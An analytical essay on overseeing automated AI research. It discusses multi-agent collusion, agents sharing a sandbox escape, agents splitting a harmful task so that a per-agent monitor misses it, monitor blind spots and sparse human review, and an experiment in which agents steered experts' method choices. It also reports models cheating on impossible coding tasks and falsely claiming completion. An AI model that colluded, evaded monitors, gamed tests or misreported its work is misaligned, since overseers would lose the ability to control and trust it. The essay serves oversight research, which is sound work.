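Pistillo and colleagues are right that companies should measure discretionary compute, because it limits the harms that need scale and nobody outside the companies knows how much there is. But discretionary compute is a poor overall measure of risk, because many harms need very little compute. The most useful single number would probably be the maximum compute that a coordinated group of agents can use without a person's approval.

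### When many agents work together

Adding agents gives a company more opportunities for something to go wrong, much as adding steps to a run does. If 100 agents each have a 1% chance of causing harm and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one causes harm is 63%. But copies of the same model tend to share its faults. In the extreme case where all 100 fail in exactly the same circumstances, the chance of any harm is only 1%, but all 100 cause it at once. The expected number of harmful agents is one in both cases. The second case is much worse if the company can recover from one harmful agent but not from 100.

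Communication between agents increases the average number that can escape, because one agent can share its discovery with the rest. Suppose 1,000 agents each independently have a 0.1% chance of finding a way out of their sandbox. If they can't communicate, one agent gets out on average. There is a 63% chance that at least one agent finds a way out, and if the first to do so tells the others, all 1,000 can use it, so on average 632 agents can get out. The agents have the same capabilities and starting permissions in both cases.

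Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, divide the ways in which groups of AI agents fail into three types:

- **Miscoordination** happens when agents want the same outcome but get in each other's way. Two agents in the training week might overwrite each other's data while trying to fix the same error.
- **Conflict** happens when agents have goals that compete. Agents working for different teams might flood the cluster's queue with jobs to keep chips away from each other.
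- **Collusion** happens when agents cooperate in a way that people don't want. An agent that reviews code might let another agent's forbidden change through.

Many familiar safety measures make agents less likely to overwrite each other's files or fight over chips, but do nothing about collusion. Agents that share goals and communicate well are less likely to have these problems, but they are better placed to collude. Pistillo and colleagues, citing Hammond and colleagues, warn that AI monitors might collude with the agents they oversee. They add that monitors may also share the agents' blind spots, which would cause similar failures without any cooperation. Using a different model as the monitor might reduce shared blind spots, though two models trained on similar data could still miss the same things.

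A group of agents can also split up a harmful task. One agent could collect credentials, a second could write a script and a third could run it, and a monitor that reads one agent's log at a time would see nothing alarming. The remedy is a monitor that follows files and messages between agents, but it has to read far more material.

Companies have a good reason to let agents communicate. In the weak-to-strong project that Wen and colleagues reported, agents worked in parallel and shared their findings. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor and the best possible result, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000 of compute. Two people had closed 23% in about a week. The method didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells, and these figures don't show how much of the success came from sharing.

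A company could keep part of that benefit by dividing its agents into separate groups. If the 1,000 agents in the earlier example work in ten groups of 100 and can communicate only within their group, the chance that at least one agent finds a way out is still 63%, but the average number of agents that can use it falls from 632 to about 95. This works only if software enforces the separation. In the Hugging Face incident, agents that were supposed to work alone exchanged messages through a shared service.

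## Whether human approval lowers the risk

A cap on compute limits how much an agent can do before it needs someone's approval. Freedom to experiment, the last of the four factors, lets the agent launch experiments without approval. Requiring approval may be the simplest safeguard a company has, because it lets a person refuse an experiment. To refuse the right ones, that person has to read the proposals and recognise what is wrong with them.

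### Four ways to involve a person

Suppose the agent takes 5,000 actions during the training week, such as editing a file or running a command, and launches 200 experiments. This work leads to one large decision about which data to use for a much bigger model. The table uses these invented numbers.

| When a person looks | What they can stop | What they can miss | Time it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
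| Before each action | A single harmful command, such as deleting the only copy of a data set | A plan whose steps all look harmless | 42 hours, at 30 seconds each |
| Before each experiment | Wasteful runs, and runs that have nothing to do with the question | Changes between runs, and misread results | 17 hours, at five minutes each |
| Before consequential decisions | A large training run on bad data, or the release of an unsafe model | Faults in the work behind the recommendation | Perhaps a day |
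| Afterwards, from the logs | The further spread of a mistake | Harm that nobody can undo | Whatever the company chooses to spend |

At thirty seconds per action, approving everything the agent does in a week would take one person more than a full working week. The agent can run all 168 hours of the week, but it would stand idle every night unless the company paid for a night shift. A reviewer could also notice a deletion in thirty seconds, but could hardly understand a change to the filtering code in that time.

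The engineer in the kernel task approves each experiment, which works well because little happens between runs. In the training week, the same rule would mostly limit compute, because a reviewer might well question a run that would use half the cluster but would have no obvious reason to refuse to train a small model on the fourteenth mixture.

Consequential decisions, such as approving a large training run, a deployment or weaker oversight of agents, are rare, so a company can spend a day on each. The weakness of human approval is that the people deciding depend on evidence the agent produced.

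Log review happens after the agent has acted, so it isn't a form of approval, but it causes no delay and can reveal patterns across a whole session. A sensible company would combine approval with log review, for instance by requiring approval for deletions and large runs and reviewing the logs for a sample of other actions.

### The case for asking first

Human approval is most useful for irreversible actions. It also works without an estimate of the agent's propensity to cause harm, which is hard to measure. For example, a person who won't let any agent delete the shared data set prevents both accidental deletion and sabotage. The approver may also know things the agent doesn't, such as that another team needs the data tomorrow.

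If a share p of proposals is harmful and the reviewer misses a share m of those, the share of all proposals that are harmful and get through is p × m. If 2% of proposals are harmful and the reviewer misses 20% of them, 0.4% of all proposals are harmful and get through, a fifth of the rate without review. A second reviewer with the same skill would reduce this to 0.08%, but only if the two made their mistakes independently.

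The miss rate m rises when reviewers are busy, and it is higher for some flaws than others. If most of an agent's remaining errors are of a kind that people overlook, m could be close to 1 for those errors, and approval would catch few of them even if it removed the more obvious mistakes.

Having someone to ask can also prevent violations, because a blocked agent can ask for help instead of breaking a rule, as one agent did in Tencent's experiment. But people who approve an agent's actions can still trust a wrong result.

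### How approval habits change

Experienced users approve fewer of an agent's actions one by one. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic studied how people supervise its coding agent, Claude Code. New users automatically approved every action in about 20% of their sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

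With experience, many people seem to stop approving actions in advance and start watching for trouble, rather than simply becoming careless. This may be a better use of their attention. The figures don't prove that experience causes the change, because people who keep using an agent may differ from those who give up, or may give it different work. Somebody also has to be watching an agent to interrupt it, and nobody watches the agent in the training week.

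Nearly half of the tool calls that agents made through Anthropic's public interface were for software engineering, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Programmers who approve bad code often find out within minutes, when a test fails, but someone who approves a badly designed experiment may never find out, so approval habits that work for programming could work poorly for research.

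Expertise may help less than one would hope. The Transmitter, a neuroscience publication, describes a test in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without an automated tool. The six most skilled readers were significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers with the tool. That group is small, and the tool was much simpler than a language model.

The Transmitter also describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents listings with manipulated prices. The estate agents relied on those prices as heavily as students did, but largely denied it, while the students admitted it. A company therefore can't learn whether its reviewers think independently just by asking them.

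### Formal and real authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Someone who signs off on a decision may have only formal authority over it.

In their model, a boss and a subordinate each try to find out which projects are worthwhile. If the boss finds out, she picks the project she likes best. If only the subordinate finds out, she accepts his proposal, provided their interests are close enough that this is better for her than doing nothing. She can still overrule him, but she doesn't know enough to have a reason to.

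Let E be the chance that the boss learns what she needs, and e the chance that the subordinate does. He then has real authority with chance (1 − E) × e. If B is the value to her of the best project, and α is the chance that his favourite is also hers, she can expect

E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

before subtracting the cost of her own investigation. Suppose a reviewer properly investigates one proposal in ten and the agent always has one ready. The agent has real authority over 90% of the decisions, even though a person signs every one. If α is 0.95, the reviewer still gets 95.5% of the best possible value. Investigating everything would add only 4.5 percentage points, which may not be worth ten times the effort.

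Approving without reading can therefore be a reasonable choice when an agent usually serves its operator well. In this simple version of the model, a proposal that doesn't suit the boss is worth nothing to her. But a proposal from a misaligned research agent could do severe damage, and an average over ordinary proposals would not reflect that risk.

The model also predicts that a boss with many subordinates will know less about each one's work, which gives the subordinates more real authority. That describes a researcher with 16 agents fairly well. Aghion and Tirole also argued that close control discourages subordinates, who make less effort to find good projects if they expect to be overruled. An AI agent has no obvious equivalent of this discouragement, so this is a weaker reason to avoid controlling it closely.

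*Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI support for managers, applies the distinction to AI systems. A system that selects the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority while managers keep formal sign-off. In the training week, the team can choose any data mixture for the larger model, but it has results only for the mixtures the agent chose to test.

### Analysts and a hidden coin toss

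Anthropic tested this kind of influence on experts in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026). Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin recruited 61 analysts with experience in causal inference, which means using data to work out what causes what. Fifty worked with Claude Code and 11 chose to work without an agent. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, the analysts had to recommend whether a fictional farming cooperative should expand or stop a programme that advised farms.

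Each analyst made four choices about method, each with two reasonable options. One choice was whether to measure productivity by harvest per hectare or per unit of cost. For every choice, the researchers secretly tossed a coin to decide which option the agent would favour. The agent had to argue for that option without misrepresenting the data, and to change its position if the evidence went against it.

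The analysts chose the favoured option 86% of the time. Without the agent's influence, they would have chosen it 50% of the time on average, whatever their own preferences, because a coin flip decided which option was favoured. For example, if 80% of them would measure harvest per hectare on their own, they would choose the favoured option 80% of the time when it was that measure and 20% of the time when it was the other, which averages 50%.

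The 86% also includes choices that would have matched anyway. If nobody deliberately did the opposite of what the agent wanted, and x is the share of choices in which the analyst would have followed the agent either way, then

x + (1 − x) / 2 = 0.86

so x is 0.72. The agent therefore settled about 72% of the choices, and the analysts' own preferences settled the rest.

The effect was large for all four choices. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* gives rates of 92% for the productivity measure, 90% for the data weighting, 82% for the comparison method and 81% for which farms to count. Analysts who had already stated a preference switched in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed with them and in 6% when it agreed.

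Mediafax reports that 77% of analysts reused the agent's arguments in at least one answer, sometimes almost word for word, while 15% credited the agent. Just over half of those who answered a final questionnaire thought the recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's. According to Obozrevatel, the agent had influenced these people about as much as it had the others.

The agents had less influence over the final recommendation. When the agent favoured expanding the programme, 54% of analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36% when it favoured something else. In a sample of 50, that gap is only four or five people. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* reports that the effect on the recommendation had a p-value of 0.037 in a simple analysis and 0.069 in the main one, which adjusted for the analysts' characteristics. Both tests were one-sided, so the evidence is weak.

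Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that analysts relied more on their numerical results at that stage. The analysts had been given a threshold for how much productivity had to improve. This is encouraging for sign-off, because a company can set similar thresholds before an experiment begins. But the numbers depend partly on the choice of methods, so an agent could influence the result before anyone compares it with the threshold.

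The experiment shows that an agent can steer experts between acceptable options without their noticing. Pistillo and colleagues go somewhat further, citing the 86% as evidence that people may approve whatever agents propose. But both options were defensible, so an analyst who accepted a good argument for one of them made no mistake, and the experiment doesn't show how often experts would approve a harmful option. The experimenters had also deliberately strengthened the agents' preferences, and they tested only one task.

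In other experiments, described by TecnoAndroid, Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro asked 3,132 people difficult questions, let them answer "I don't know", and gave some of them wrong suggestions from an AI. The people given wrong suggestions said "I don't know" far less often. Their accuracy fell to about a third of what it was without AI, while their confidence nearly doubled. Paying for right answers and penalising wrong ones helped only slightly. A research team would probably do better, because the participants were not experts reviewing work in their own field.

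In the Anthropic study, analysts with an agent took a median of 65 minutes, compared with 90 for those without, and 3 of 50 made serious errors of method, compared with 6 of 11. The groups aren't comparable, because the analysts who declined the agent had less experience on average. Still, a company might reasonably let analysts use an agent and accept some influence on their work in exchange for fewer mistakes, unless the influence always pushed in the same direction, because thousands of copies of one model could then push the entire company's research that way.

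### How much people read afterwards

Review after the fact now depends mostly on AI. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts (records of agents' sessions) a week. According to Pistillo and colleagues, other AI systems filter and summarise the flags, and people then read about 50 transcripts, or one in 2,000 of those flagged.

Anthropic also says that its monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand. Pistillo and colleagues combine this with the numbers above to estimate that there are 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, of which people read between 0.00005% and 0.0001%. They infer from OpenAI's reports that a person reviewed between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding sessions.

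The Anthropic estimate assumes that the flag rate and the weekly count describe the same monitoring. It covers only the company's most-used internal platform, and it counts only dedicated safety review, not researchers reading their own agents' work. The figure is good evidence that few transcripts get an independent human check, but researchers may still read the rest.

Reviewing a tiny share of the flags could still be enough if the filters worked very well. Suppose 100 of the 100,000 flags point to serious problems. Reading fifty flags a week at random would reveal one of these problems about every 20 weeks, whereas with a perfect filter all fifty would point to serious problems. The system's safety therefore depends on the filters, and Anthropic says it did not extensively evaluate the summarising and human review steps.

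The speed of human review also matters. Anthropic says people almost always review a transcript within a week of its creation, and within a few days early in a deployment. By then, the training week could be over and the larger model already in training. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person started reviewing the case three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

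A surge in flags would make the delays worse. If one incident produced 5,000 flags, clearing them at 50 a week would take almost two years. Pistillo and colleagues accept that people could work faster in an emergency, though nobody outside the companies knows how much faster. A company might also respond by letting AI systems close flags, so Pistillo and colleagues want it to report those closures separately.

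### What waiting costs

By Anthropic's figure, Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. Eliminating that wait would cut a 100-minute session to about 20 minutes, while doubling the agent's own speed would cut it only to about 90.

This is an example of Amdahl's law, which the computer scientist Gene Amdahl's work on parallel processors inspired. If h is the share of the original time that people's steps take, and the rest becomes s times as fast, then

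overall speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h) / s)

As agents get faster, the case for dropping human approval gets stronger, because approval takes up a larger share of each project. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, including 10 for human approval. Skipping the approvals would save 10% of the time. If agents then do the other 90 hours of work in 9, the project takes 19 hours, and skipping the same approvals would let the company work more than twice as fast.

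Competition adds to this pressure. Pistillo and colleagues point out that AI companies expect an early lead to last once models help to build their successors, which makes every delay look like a serious setback. People may also start to hurry, and Anthropic has acknowledged that "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand".

But the 80% figure probably overstates how much sign-off slows research, because many researchers run several agents at once and can keep working while one session is idle. Some of the waiting is presumably time when a person is asleep or thinking about what to ask next. In Anthropic's research on how people use Claude Code, people mostly decide what to build and the agent decides how, so some of the human input is assigning work rather than approving it.

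How much approval slows research also depends on how long the experiment takes. Waiting 10 minutes for approval triples the duration of a five-minute test, but adds less than 3% to a six-hour run. Large runs are also the ones most worth checking. A company can therefore keep requiring approval for them without losing much speed, even if it lets agents launch small tests freely.

### When the reviewer can't judge the result

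Even an expert with plenty of time may be unable to tell whether a piece of alignment research is right. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, described this problem in *Crisp and Fuzzy Tasks* (2024). As Bowkis and colleagues explain his distinction, a crisp task, such as a mathematical proof, has clear criteria for success. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a research paper implies, lacks clear criteria, and experts may disagree about whether it was done well.

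Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, people can reliably tell whether a picture shows a bus, even though nobody can state exactly what makes it show one. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks that people systematically misjudge, and they think alignment research has many of them.

Researchers can test whether a model is more capable by scoring it on a benchmark, but they can't test whether it is safe by releasing it and seeing whether it causes a disaster. They have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much the results reveal about the model they care about.

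A company must eventually combine such results into an overall safety assessment, which Bowkis and colleagues define as an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming, meaning secretly pursuing a hidden goal. The results are hard to combine because they share assumptions. Suppose reviewers initially see an even chance that a model is scheming, and then read ten papers. Each paper reports its results correctly, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the model isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But suppose that, even after reading them, there is a 10% chance that all ten rest on the same false assumption and are not evidence either way. The chance of scheming is then about 5%, or 50 times higher.

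Human researchers make such errors too. Bowkis and colleagues expect the errors of AI agents to be harder to catch, partly because training on human feedback rewards work that looks right to people, so the mistakes that survive it will tend to be ones people don't notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no reviewer thinks to look for. For example, an agent might give a test file a name that reveals what the test is about to the model being tested. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so agreement between them is weak evidence that they are right.

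None of this requires the agent to have bad aims. Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Reviewers can catch many such errors now. The prediction that the errors will become harder to catch and the comparison with human research are both based on argument.

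Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, is more hopeful in *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025). He expects reviewers to find empirical alignment research, which is based on experiments, easier to judge than conceptual work, which people have to evaluate mainly by thinking about it. He suggests that automating empirical research first could help with the rest, for example by improving people's understanding of how models generalise from their training.

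Automating empirical work first seems sensible, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that early automation would leave the most important judgements to people. But they doubt that empirical work is as clear-cut as it looks. An agent that searches for bad behaviour in a model has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test and how to interpret an ambiguous answer. Each decision affects whether the experiment means anything. Anthropic's analysts followed their agents on similar choices of method.

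Most sciences have corrected bad judgements through trial and error, as physicists did when they abandoned the aether, a substance they once thought carried light. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment can't rely on this, because a company might deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the error. Their argument is strongest for models that could cause irreversible harm. They agree that misalignment in present models is often easy to see, so companies can still learn from failures. Chen and colleagues used a program to score their agents, and they warn in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) that the agents' success may not carry over to research that is hard to supervise.

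AI could also help people judge claims. In one proposed method, debate, two AI systems argue about a claim until a person has to settle only one small point. Bowkis and colleagues think such methods may help if each smaller question is easier than the original. But a safety assessment also has to recombine answers that share assumptions, and they see no good way to do that yet.

Human review stopped weak research in one small test. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. These reviewers had a big advantage because they had already worked on the same questions. A team that hands an agent a week of training won't have already done the work itself, so its approval would be less informative. Two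 papers are also too few to estimate how often reviewers catch bad research.

### Reserved decisions and planted flaws

Even if people can't check everything, a company can reserve some decisions for them. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to publish a list of these decisions. Their examples include costly training runs, internal and external deployments, weakening the oversight of agents, and pausing development on safety grounds. They also want companies to disclose any case in which an agent made a reserved decision.

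A list of decisions reserved for humans would require little change, because senior staff and safety committees already make these decisions. It would mainly prevent a company from quietly handing them to AI under pressure to go faster. But it would protect only formal authority, because an executive could comply by approving a deployment after reading an AI's summary of an AI's safety tests.

Pistillo and colleagues therefore propose testing the reviewers too. A company would plant flaws in agents' work, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, and count how many get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. It would also plant bad proposals among the decisions reserved for humans and count how many of those proposals the reviewers reject. American airport security already projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays, and clinical laboratories have to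 analyse samples for which the regulator already knows the correct results.

This would supply the missing value of m in the calculation of what approval is worth. Apollo has run such tests on monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers who back up those monitors. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, by Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), lists controlled tests of oversight among 14 measurements that companies could track, and suggests that companies could share the sensitive measurements only with governments or auditors.

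Testing reviewers with planted flaws has two limits. Reviewers who suspect a test pay more attention, so the results would probably overstate how many flaws they normally catch. The testers can also plant only flaws they have thought of, and Bowkis and colleagues worry most about flaws the testers haven't thought of. They suggest a harder version in which one team has an agent hide errors throughout a body of research, and another team tries to find them with AI help. They also propose having non-experts review work that experts can check, to learn which review methods help people judge work they don't fully understand.

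Anthropic has moved part of the way towards reserving decisions for people. In its stock-market filing of 2 November 2026, it said it did not expect to be able to use Claude safely to develop future frontier models fully autonomously, without substantial human oversight or understanding of the process. The Romanian site Ziare.com reports this in *Anthropic avertizează asupra riscului de a pierde controlul asupra inteligenței artificiale*. Pistillo and colleagues quote the company as considering a requirement for "human review and approval of certain decisions" as agents take on more of its research, but it has not said which decisions. The training week would stay the same if the requirement covered only the release of finished models, but if it covered the choice of a successor's training data, a person would have to approve the agent's recommendation before the larger run.
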